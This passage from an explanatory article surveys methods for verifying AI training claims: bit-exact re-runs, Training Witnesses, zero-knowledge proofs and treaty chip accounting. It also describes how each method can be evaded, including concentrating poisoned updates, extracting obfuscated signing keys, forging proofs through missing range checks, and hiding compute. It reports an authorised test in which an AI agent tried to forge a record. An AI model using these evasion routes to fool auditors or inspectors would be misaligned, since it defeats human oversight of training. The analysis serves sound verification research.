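Another approach is to make all chips add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library called RepOps that does this. Most of the team works at Gensyn, which is building a network where people sell computing power to strangers. Multiplying two matrices requires many separate sums. RepOps lets the chip work on different sums in parallel but adds the terms of each one in a fixed order. The method needs no rounding log and doesn't depend on errors staying within the extra digits, which Arun's team says nobody can guarantee.

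Verde is a procedure for resolving disagreements between two providers. A customer gives both the same training job, and each runs all of it with RepOps. If their final fingerprints match, the customer accepts the result. If not, the providers first find the training step where they diverged. If each keeps 20 checkpoints, for example, they compare fingerprints, re-run the first segment on which they disagree while saving 20 more, and repeat until they reach a single step. Each provider then re-runs less than 6 percent of the training in total.

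The two providers then divide that step into individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and compare fingerprints of the inputs and outputs. The referee, who may be the customer, recomputes only the first disputed operation. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. An honest provider always wins such a dispute. If both providers are dishonest and return the same false result, no dispute arises.

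With RepOps, training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67 percent longer than with standard software on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. The 2025 version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, whereas developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, mostly using numbers with fewer bits.

Gensyn has since removed the limit to one GPU. It trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on a cluster. Anyone can re-run one of the model's training steps on an ordinary GPU, a laptop processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits. To make this possible, Donaghy and colleagues also had to fix the order in which the cluster's machines combine their gradients. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the list of files, so an auditor with one machine gets the same batches as the cluster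 did.

No single auditor could repeat the run on such hardware, so the researchers propose that many people each check a few steps. If together they check every step, nobody can hide even a few poisoned examples, but checking only one percent is an ordinary spot check. The run used only 3.3 percent of its hardware's capacity, about a tenth of what optimised software achieves. Everything about the model is public, which few commercial developers would accept.

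### What exact runs cost large developers

Large developers also want exact runs because, when two runs should match to the last bit, any difference points to a bug or a faulty chip. Zhou's team, which includes researchers at ByteDance, uses such comparisons to debug production training. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry. Determinism can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent, but better scheduling made one of the slowest parts, a stage of the gradient calculation, up to 1.28 times faster.

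The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a much lower performance overhead, which it calls "minimal". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for all stages of training and for the model's later use. The company built it for debugging and consistent behaviour, not for inspectors.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that the model generates, so variation in that text matters here too. A server usually answers many requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that this causes most of the variation in hosted models' answers, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Its first fix caused a 61.5 percent slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced this to about 34 percent within weeks, and *Detent* (2026) reports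 running close to normal speed.

These figures mostly concern determinism on one type of hardware. A verifier would have to match the developer's chip model, software, batch size and division of the model among chips, all of which can change the result, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). Agreement between different chips still adds more overhead, as OPEN-1B shows. For inference, though, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU for the layers that multiply inputs by weights.

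*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". The evidence supports this when the verifier uses the same type of chip as the developer. The method also works on different hardware, but it is still resource-intensive for training.

### Signed records made during training

Training Witnesses, the system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, avoids differences between machines by doing the re-runs on the trainer's own hardware while training is under way. A trusted program runs beside the training code and does the following at every update:

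1. It fingerprints the batch, the current weights and the optimizer state, which includes the running averages of past gradients.
2. After the update, it fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It computes a random-looking number from the record so far, which selects about 1 percent of updates for a re-run.
4. If it has selected this update, it repeats it from the saved starting point and compares the results.
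5. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one and discards the signing key.

The program records the result before the trainer learns whether a re-run will take place, so the trainer can't behave honestly only when it will be checked. The verifier only has to read the signed record, without repeating any training. In the tests, a single processor core could do this.

The program also has to stop the trainer from hiding a dataset in the training code and training the model on it without declaring the batches. It therefore records the compiled code for one update and measures its size.

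The researchers tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, split across two H100 GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

### How the weight fingerprint works

Fingerprinting billions of weights in full after every update would be slow, so the program first shrinks them. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q,

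R = θQ

and fingerprints R instead. The columns of Q are random directions at right angles to one another. If a row of θ has 2,000 weights and Q has 20 columns, that row becomes 20 numbers.

A change δ to the row goes unnoticed only if δQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that, with a random Q, any such change must alter more weights than Q has columns, which means at least 21 weights in this example. During each re-run, the program also compares one randomly chosen weight directly. This comparison is more likely to expose a change that alters more weights.

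The soundness theorem combines these checks. If a record contains at least k false updates, the chance that the verifier accepts it is at most εᵏ, where

ε = 1 − p × g ÷ N

apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. Here p is the share of updates that the program re-runs, N is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change has to alter.

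This guarantee is much weaker than it looks. With p = 1 percent, g = 21 and N = 2 billion, the guaranteed chance of catching one false update is about one in ten billion. Over a million false updates, the guaranteed chance of catching at least one is about 0.01 percent. The formula allows for the worst case, in which a trainer who knows Q alters a single row in a way that doesn't show up in the projection. If the hidden change affected every row of the model, the guaranteed chance would rise to about one in 10,000 per update.

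The system does far better against ordinary cheating. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer state as well as the weights, and a re-run compares the full optimizer state. Each false update of this kind has a 1 percent chance of being detected, as in any random spot check of that size.

### Attacks on Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma tested the system with both kinds of cheating. In one set of tests, they secretly added, removed or replaced training text. The system was nearly certain to detect any amount that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. This includes undeclared additions, which the memorization test often misses. But Liu and Sharma spread the false text evenly over the run. An attacker who packed it into ten updates would escape detection about nine times out of ten.

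In another test, the researchers altered an honestly trained model with 100 million weights to behave differently on chosen texts while keeping the projection the same. The system detected every altered model the paper reports, even when the researchers restricted the changes to directions that Q ignores. Such changes would be undetectable in exact arithmetic, so the detections presumably depended on rounding errors, which a more careful attacker might be able to avoid.

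The researchers also gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid but false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. No outside group appears to have published an attack or an audit.

The agent was attacking the obfuscated program on the trainer's machine, on which the rest of the scheme depends. The mathematical proof assumes a slower system that could cryptographically prove what it executed, and the obfuscated program replaces that system. A trainer who extracted the program's secret keys could sign an entirely invented record. The program also has to share some of its working environment with the trainer's code, and the paper calls its protection there "best-effort". The proof therefore covers the low-overhead version only if the trainer can't break the obfuscation.

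### Paying strangers to compute

Gensyn originally planned to use proof-of-learning. Its *Litepaper* (2022) adopted the checkpoints, partial re-runs and distance threshold from Jia's team. Verifiers would set the threshold by repeating parts of a job and measuring how much the results varied. The company added deposits that cheats would lose and rewards for people who caught a careless verifier. Gensyn now marks this design as out of date, and its *Verde Verification System In Production* lists the spoofing attacks as a weakness of proof-of-learning.

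Verde has replaced it, but the products that use Verde don't yet train models. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a service in which several providers run the same evaluation of an AI model and Verde settles any disagreement. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes a related tool that issues receipts for a model's answers, which others can check by running the same job. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* reports that the company's network opened in April 2026 with a prediction market as its first application, and lists auditable training among the products still to come.

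For training, Gensyn suggests a cheaper version of Verde in which one provider does the whole job and another re-runs a single random segment. A provider who cheats would risk a penalty much larger than the payment. If the verifier checks one segment in 20, a provider who fakes one segment has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection, so the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain from cheating. This can work when the gain is a month's rent on some GPUs, but no financial penalty could offset the gain to a state that believes a secret model would give it a military advantage.

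Commercial use quickly shows whether results agree to the last bit when strangers run the same job on mismatched hardware, and the money at stake gives people a reason to look for faults. But the providers run jobs that a customer has fully specified, with data they are allowed to see. Such a market provides no evidence about secret training runs, two providers who collude, or an attacker who doesn't mind losing a deposit. If no one reports fraud, that may only mean that the possible winnings are small.

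### Which assumptions changed

The table shows how the newer schemes avoid the two assumptions that failed in the 2021 check, and what they rely on instead.

| Scheme | Assumption removed | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | False steps miss by more than the noise; checking the largest updates is enough | Rounding errors stay within known limits, and at least one honest auditor repeats the run |
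| Verde with two full runs | The same two | At least one provider is honest, and all chips follow the same arithmetic rules |
| OPEN-1B | The same two, if auditors cover every step | Enough honest auditors take part, and the developer publishes everything |
| Training Witnesses | The same two, by random re-runs on the same machine | The trainer can't tamper with the program on its own machine |

The 2021 protocol also relied on precedence, the assumption that nobody can invent a valid training history for a finished model using little compute. Srivastava's method and Verde don't need this assumption when the customer fixes the starting weights, data and settings before training. Training Witnesses doesn't need it as long as the program that signs the record is secure. But if a developer hands over a record only after training, exact re-running can't replace precedence, because a path of real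 training steps would still pass even if it took little compute to produce. The path would have to end at exactly the stolen weights, which makes it harder to find than one that only has to come close, but nobody has proved that finding it is infeasible.

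## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Exact re-running removes the tolerance, but the verifier must either see the data and weights or trust a program on the trainer's own machine. A zero-knowledge proof of training requires neither. The developer publishes commitments to its data, starting weights and finished weights, along with a proof that running the stated training procedure on that data and those starting weights produces the finished weights. The verifier can check the proof in seconds and learns nothing else about the data or weights. The procedure usually has to be public because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, it is built into the program that checks the proof.

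Unlike proof-of-learning, these proofs have a soundness theorem. It shows that anyone who could get a false statement accepted with more than a tiny probability could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, such as finding two files with the same fingerprint. The verifier also doesn't need a tolerance, because the proof concerns equations between whole numbers, which can be checked exactly.

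The theorem guarantees only that the statement is true, and the statement is usually that training in the declared way on some data matching the commitment produces the finished weights. Like an exact re-run, a zero-knowledge proof of training can't replace precedence.

### One training step as a set of equations

The developer first commits to the step's starting weights, its batch of data and the resulting weights. These commitments are more flexible than ordinary fingerprints because the developer can later prove facts about the committed numbers without revealing them.

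Next, the developer writes the step's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers. Training uses fractions, so the developer multiplies everything by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.5 becomes 500, a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 100 and a gradient of 0.237 becomes 237. Multiplying the last two gives 23,700, which is 1,000 times too large for the scale. The developer has to divide by 1,000 and drop the remainder, which takes three conditions:

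100 × 237 = 1,000 × q + r

0 ≤ r < 1,000

new weight = 500 − q

Only q = 23 and r = 700 satisfy the first two conditions, so the new weight must be 477, or 0.477. The second condition is called a range check.

The gradient computation must also be written as equations. Most of it is matrix multiplication, which is easy to write this way because it consists of sums of products. Exponentials and similar functions are harder, so the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs.

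A real training step involves billions of such equations, too many for the verifier to check one by one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of the resources these proofs require, describes the usual solution, a procedure called sumcheck. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the prover sends a simple polynomial, the verifier replies with a random number, and the number of terms left in the sum halves. A prover who started with a false total has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. For matrix products the polynomials have degree two, and two different ones agree at two points at most. A cheating prover therefore gets through a round only if the verifier's random number happens to be one of those points.

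A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. If the verifier draws from about 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, the chance that a false total goes undetected is at most 60 in 2²⁵⁶, or less than 1 in 10⁷⁵. At the end, the verifier checks one remaining value against the commitments.

Finally, the prover joins the steps by using the same commitment for the weights after step 1 and before step 2, so nobody can swap the model in between. In Kaizen, a system from 2024, each new proof also proves that the previous one passed verification, so the last proof covers the whole run. According to a table by Liang and colleagues, that proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify. Neither figure grows with the length of the run.

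### What a proof costs

In 2023, Garg and colleagues published the first practical protocols for proofs of training. The protocols covered logistic regression, a simple statistical method for sorting examples into classes. Policharla, a co-author of the paper, cites coming regulation such as the EU's AI Act as a reason for the work in a 2024 summary, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. When Liang's team ran the software for a model with about 1,000 weights, the preparatory commitments took an hour and making the 350-megabyte proof took another ten minutes.

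Later systems handle neural networks, but most of their published times are for a single training step. The table shows those times multiplied by 78,000, the number of steps in the 2021 proof-of-learning runs. The figure for zkDL comes from *zkDL* (2023), the next two from Liang's comparison, and the last from Xia's review. VeriLoRA proves a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

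| System | Model | Proving one step | Proving 78,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 second | Under 22 hours |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 image network, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes | 2.2 years |
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2 image network, 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes | 10 months |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | Fine-tuning language models of 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes | 4 to 7 months |

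The systems prove different networks and join the steps differently, so their times are not directly comparable. But Kaizen's 15 minutes is clearly not a lower limit for a network of its size. Several machines could also prove different steps at once, which would shorten the wait without reducing the total work.

Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as carrying it out. At that ratio, proving the main training stage of the 32-billion-weight language model Olmo 3 would take about a billion chip-hours and cost about $2 billion. Proving full training may be much more expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring the cost for Olmo 3 to about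 $1 trillion.

Proofs take a lot of time and memory to produce, for several reasons. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and the job fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Xia's team measured six provers and found that the slowest operation depended on the proof system and the length of the text, so a chip that speeds up one operation may do little to reduce the total time.

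*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids the computation needed to prove every step of a long training run by proving instead that the finished model is close to the best possible model for the committed data. This suits methods such as logistic regression, which have one best solution. A deep network's training error has many low points, and being near one of them is weak evidence of how the developer trained the model.

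### The gap between the proof and the chip

All the systems in the table prove arithmetic on scaled whole numbers, but developers train large models with floating-point numbers, which chips round in their own way after each operation. Peigné's team objects that such a proof verifies a different computation from the one the chips performed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) acknowledges the difference in its soundness claim, which holds "under quantization/approximation tolerances".

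Unless a developer trains in the same arithmetic the proof uses, the model it releases would differ slightly from the one in the proof, and the verifier would again need a rule for how much difference to accept.

The design by Peigné and colleagues is an attempt to prove the floating-point computation itself, at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights. It does this by proving only small samples of the run:

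1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed description of the training procedure. The description stays private, so the architecture does too.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves one full training step on them. This ties the description to software that really runs.
3. During training, the developer's chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Devices on the network cables, called taps, separately fingerprint the traffic between machines.
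4. After the record is fixed, the verifier reveals which steps and values it wants to check. The developer repeats those computations on its own chips.
5. The developer then proves that the repeated values match the fingerprints and that a random sample of them follows from the inputs, including the chip's rounding.

The sampling in the last step makes the design computationally feasible. Checking every multiplication in one training step would take about 170 years on 1,024 graphics processors, at the proving speed the paper assumes. If the prover instead checks 4,605 random entries of each large matrix, an error in at least 1 percent of the entries has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ of going undetected. Errors in fewer entries are more likely to go undetected.

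The proofs can also include a running count of the operations used, and the developer must show that this count is below a declared limit. The taps would expose extra steps on the monitored machines, but not a training run elsewhere.

Most of the paper's figures are calculations:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making runs exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, on eight H100 chips |
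| Slowdown from fingerprinting | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimated for software that still needs optimising |
| Proof of one full step, 405 billion weights | 7 hours on 1,024 graphics processors, or $14,000 | Calculated |
| Mixed audit of a 100,000-step run | $326,000 | Calculated |

The team also benchmarked communication between chips but did not run a proof of a training step. The calculated costs assume that each processor can prove a million basic equations per second, which the team concedes may be optimistic.

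The low-cost mixed audit includes only ten full steps, and most of its other checks test a single operation. The paper's main security estimate instead assumes that the verifier samples 1,000 steps. If 1 percent of the run's steps were false, about one such audit in 23,000 would miss all of them. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the assumed $100 million training budget, and a single false step in a run of 100,000 would still have a 99 percent chance of going unchecked. Peigné and colleagues therefore call their scheme, which spot-checks training without revealing the developer's secrets, "detection-grade, not universal".

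The design also assumes that nobody tampers with the taps or colludes with whoever controls them, which the cryptography can't guarantee. The taps also don't capture traffic between chips inside one machine. According to the paper, a run of this size can be expected to produce between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors. The verifier can't treat each of them as fraud, so a cheat might disguise deliberate changes as hardware faults.

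The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic for a language model with at least a million weights, which nobody has done. A fundamental obstacle to that proof would force a redesign. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Peigné's team expects a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months if work on all these problems goes well. The words "is possible" in the title are therefore a forecast, based on a detailed plan and measurements of one part of it.

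The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a more cautious design. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses taps and random samples, but its first choice is to examine the samples on computers cut off from any network. Zero-knowledge proofs are a "tentative plan B" if they mature.

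### Proofs that allow for rounding

A newer line of work makes room for rounding in the theorem. Write C(x) for the exact result of a calculation and y for the result that the prover claims. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, set two thresholds, Δ₀ and the larger Δ. The verifier

- always accepts an honest prover if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀;
- rejects with high probability if |y − C(x)| > Δ.

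Between the two thresholds, either verdict is possible.

Adding a little slack to each check in the exact procedure could let a prover cheat. In ordinary sumcheck, a wrong polynomial almost never gives the right value at a random point, but it can much more easily give a value that is nearly right. A cheating prover could use this to shrink the error slightly in every round until it fell within the slack. Bitan and colleagues proved limits on this kind of cheating for sumcheck in work presented at Eurocrypt 2026. Das's team extended the approach to whole calculations built from additions and multiplications. They choose the slack for each check by working backwards from the inputs, so that a large error in the result almost certainly remains too large at every later check.

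Unlike the tolerance in proof-of-learning, this one has a theorem behind it, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But someone still has to choose Δ. If Δ were larger than the training step, a false step could pass for the same reason as in 2021, so the verifier would have to scale Δ to the size of the step.

The method is also hard to apply to long runs. The number of digits the theorem requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of sequential operations, and a training run has an enormous number of these. The 2021 repetitions of whole runs suggest that rounding also carries an honest run far from the exact result. The method therefore looks better suited to single steps, with a separate limit on how much error may build up across them.

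Das's team proves theorems but doesn't give proving times for a neural network. The most immediate use of their work may be to make other designs more efficient. Peigné and colleagues hope that approximate sumcheck could replace their sampling of matrix entries and reduce the main overhead of their proofs by a factor of 10 to 100.

### A proof about the finished model's score

Liang's zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, has the most impressive figures for large models. For a language model with 13 billion weights and a test text of 512 tokens, generating the proof takes 131 seconds, and the verifier checks it in under half a second. Committing to the weights takes about half an hour more, but only has to be done once per model.

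The 131 seconds is a sum of times for separate operations. Liang's team ran these operations on made-up numbers in the shapes a 13-billion-weight model would use, and estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. The total covers the main operations, not a complete proof for a real model.

Although zkLLMPoT's name ends in "proof of training", the developer proves only how well the committed model predicts the auditor's text, not how the model was trained. The proof contains no gradients, weight updates or training data, so the length of the training run doesn't affect how much computation the proof requires.

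Suppose a company says that it fine-tuned a model on biomedical papers. In a published experiment cited by Liang and colleagues, such training reduced the average error on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could choose new papers, ask for a proof of the model's error on them, and check whether it was close to 0.99. The theorem behind the proof would rule out a false score. But a thief who had copied the model would get the same score, and so would a developer who had used forbidden data or ten times the declared computation. Liang and colleagues say that such a proof should not be taken to guarantee the model's provenance.

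The system is useful for claims such as a fairness score or an exam result on questions chosen after the weights were fixed, but it covers none of the four kinds of training claim. A good score on fresh exam questions would show only that the model didn't depend on having memorised the old ones, which it could still have seen.

### False statements with valid proofs

Cryptographic proofs have also failed, in two different ways. The first concerns the verifier's random numbers. Sumcheck needs a verifier who replies with random numbers in every round, which is inconvenient if thousands of people want to check the same proof. Developers therefore use the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover calculates each "random" reply as a hash, or fingerprint, of everything sent so far. Anyone can repeat the calculation later.

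The usual security argument treats the hash function as a source of perfectly random answers, but a real hash function is a short public program. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to exploit this difference in a standard type of proof system built on sumcheck. They designed a program that can compute the hash function and so predict the verifier's replies. A cheating prover could then produce a proof of a false result for that program that the verifier would accept. The Cryptography Engineering blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that idealised models of hash functions can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

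The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that practical attacks will follow. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he describes the result as exciting in theory but the situations it covers as "highly contrived". An honest training program has no reason to calculate the proof system's hash function. The danger arises when the prover writes the program, because one that looks harmless could contain the attack.

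The verifier can therefore protect itself by fixing the program in advance. In Peigné's design, the program inside the proof is a public checker, and the developer's private description is only an input to it. An inspector who deals directly with a developer can also send its own random numbers instead of using Fiat–Shamir. Systems like Kaizen can't do this because they must verify earlier proofs inside later ones with no inspector present. Das's team offers a proof that also avoids Fiat–Shamir and takes one message in each direction, but it convinces only the verifier who sent the first message.

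Programmers can also apply Fiat–Shamir wrongly. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, examined whether real software matches the theory. In weak Fiat–Shamir, the software leaves part of the public statement out of the hash. A cheater can then see the "random" replies before choosing the missing part to fit them. Including the entire statement in the hash fixes this.

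The second kind of failure is a missing equation. In the worked example, the range check required r to be less than 1,000. Without it, a prover could choose q = −400 and r = 423,700. The first equation would still hold, since −400,000 + 423,700 = 23,700, but the new weight would be 900 instead of 477. The prover could reach any weight it wanted this way, and the proof would still be valid for the equations the programmer had written.

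Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, note that attackers have used missing checks in deployed systems to forge transactions. Checks made up as much as 48.7 percent of the equations in the systems they examined, which tempts programmers to remove some. Many checks are redundant, but it is easy to remove one too many. If x + y = 10, for example, checking that x lies between 0 and 10 makes the same check on y unnecessary, and vice versa, but removing both checks would allow x to be a million.

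The tool built by Xue's team removes a check only if the remaining equations still imply it, and it rejects circular arguments. On average, it reduced proving time by a third. It can't add a check that the programmer forgot, so someone still has to compare the equations with the intended computation. The team worked on proofs that a finished model produced a given output. Proofs of training must also cover gradients and weight updates, which leaves more room for omissions.

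Programmers can repair a missing check without a new theory, unlike the faults in proof-of-learning, but a missing check may be harder to notice. Someone who suspects that a proof-of-learning record is false can plot the checkpoints and look at the training images. A zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide this information, and a forged one can look just like an honest one.

### What the committed data really are

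Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer trained on the data that matches a fingerprint. It doesn't check the developer's description of that data, so a developer who labels a collection of malware manuals "licensed web text" can prove its training run as easily as one who labels its data accurately.

Developers can prove some facts about the data too. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* rejects a proof if any training example is missing from an approved list or if the run exceeds a quota for some type of data. Peigné's design would let a developer prove that a public classifier, a program that labels text, flags less than a set share of the dataset. The verifier must then trust whoever drew up the list, or rely on a classifier that the developer can study in advance and learn to evade.

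A publisher or archive could also vouch for the data it supplied. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes tools that prove a file came from a particular website. In its example, the tool can show that a weather report came from the named site, but not that it was raining in New York.

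## What an AI treaty would need verified, and where training records fit

A treaty inspector has to find out whether anyone has broken a given rule, perhaps with an undisclosed model. Training records could help much more with some of the rules proposed in 2025 and 2026 than with others.

### Rules that inspectors would have to check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations used in training and restrict dangerous AI research. Whoever trains a model would have to claim that they stayed under the limit. The research restriction involves no training claim, since someone can work out a better training method on paper.

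Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the government block risky training and make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A treaty could contain the same rules. A dated commitment to the finished weights would show that the model existed 90 days ago, but not that it had gone unused since then. To check that, inspectors would have to monitor the computers that could run it. A training transcript handed over at the end of a run would come too late for anyone to block the run.

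AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is about controlling when developers reach a given level of capability, first in one country and then perhaps internationally. Controlling this timing depends on test results, so a training record would help only to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer trained.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives limits on weapons data as an example of a possible rule. The methods it describes might confirm that 90 percent of a large model's training data complied with a rule, but not necessarily all of it.

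None of these rules depends directly on "I trained this model" or "I spent at least this much computation", the two claims Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to support.

### Shavit's plan for chips, inspectors and transcripts

Shavit gave training transcripts a central place in enforcing limits on training. The 2023 plan works as follows:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory and keep a directory of their owners.
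2. At random moments, each chip's built-in software pauses the chip, copies the model weights in its memory and stores a fingerprint of them.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer supplies a transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. The inspectors check the transcript and then see from it whether the run broke a rule.

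The snapshots have to be taken at random moments, or the developer could load harmless weights just before each one. Large models are spread over many chips, so a snapshot holds only a piece of the model and doesn't show how big the run was. The developer must therefore explain every snapshot that inspectors find, including those from small runs.

Inspectors don't need to visit every chip. Suppose a forbidden run uses a share q of a developer's chips, and each of those chips holds an incriminating snapshot with probability m. If inspectors examine n chips, they find at least one such snapshot with probability

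1 − (1 − q × m)ⁿ

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would occupy at least 4,030 H100 chips. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, q is about 4 percent. With a snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, m is 95 percent. About 60 chip inspections over the year would then give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. For a run the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips for the same chance.

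These figures count only operations beyond the legal limit, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit look like those from a legal run. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, unless inspectors set their own threshold at half the legal limit.

Shavit also estimated that catching training runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips, and ten million may now be too low. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023 alone.

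Step 4 is the weak point, because a false transcript that passes turns an incriminating snapshot into evidence of a legal run. Shavit modelled this check on proof-of-learning after Zhang's and Fang's teams had published their spoofs, and cites both. He acknowledges that the existing schemes relied on rules of thumb and that there "may be a long way to go" before a method is both efficient and hard to spoof. A year later, Reuel and colleagues still listed this as an open problem.

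Shavit's interim answer is to keep some of the inspectors' tests secret, so the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing all of them. The IAEA also keeps some of its methods secret. This secrecy might deter a cautious state from cheating, but it does little to help a government decide whether to sign, because the government can't judge tests that nobody will describe.

### Accounting for every chip

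Even a perfect record or proof of one run can't rule out a second run on other machines, so inspectors also have to find out what the rest of the chips were doing.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into four checks:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

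Transcripts and cryptographic proofs help mainly with the first two. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is weakest.

Compute accounting is meant to deal with the third. Inspectors measure how long the chips were running, for instance with electricity meters, and compare this with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

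Suppose, for example, that a state runs 150,000 chips for 100 days, or 360 million chip-hours, and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The state declares several training runs, each below a limit of 10²⁶ operations, totaling 3.9 × 10²⁶. If inspectors assume that the chips achieved 30 percent of their peak, the declared runs account for all the chip-hours. If the chips achieved 40 percent, the runs took only 270 million chip-hours, and the remaining 90 million would be enough for a secret run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

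One of Baker's versions of the method therefore has inspectors assume that the chips worked efficiently. This would put honest developers with slow software under suspicion. The OPEN-1B run, for example, gave up most of its speed to be exactly reproducible, so it would look like cover for a run many times larger. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to reach the expected efficiency.

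Training software also repeats some calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors allow for this repetition, a developer could use some of the allowance to hide undeclared computation.

A state hiding work within a single run wants to understate the computation. If inspectors also add up chip-hours, the state has to explain the hours its secret run took, and it could do so by declaring a legal run that never happened. A false record that takes much less computation than real training, like the spoofs by Fang's team, would work well for this. Precedence therefore matters for arms inspection as well as for catching thieves.

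The chip accounting helps the transcript check in return. Baker and colleagues note that if inspectors can account for the chips, a state can't use more computation to forge a run than the declared run would have taken. This would rule out the cheat Shavit describes, who uses twice the computation. But the two checks then depend on each other, so a state that defeats one has a better chance of defeating the other.

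Meters are useless in data centres that inspectors don't know about, so both plans rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips, which makes new chips fairly easy to follow. The millions already sold are harder to follow because nobody had tracked them centrally when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

They would rather track chips than search for buildings. Better methods of distributed training could let developers split one large run across several sites of around 5,000 chips each, and sites of that size are easy to hide. Searching may work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips.

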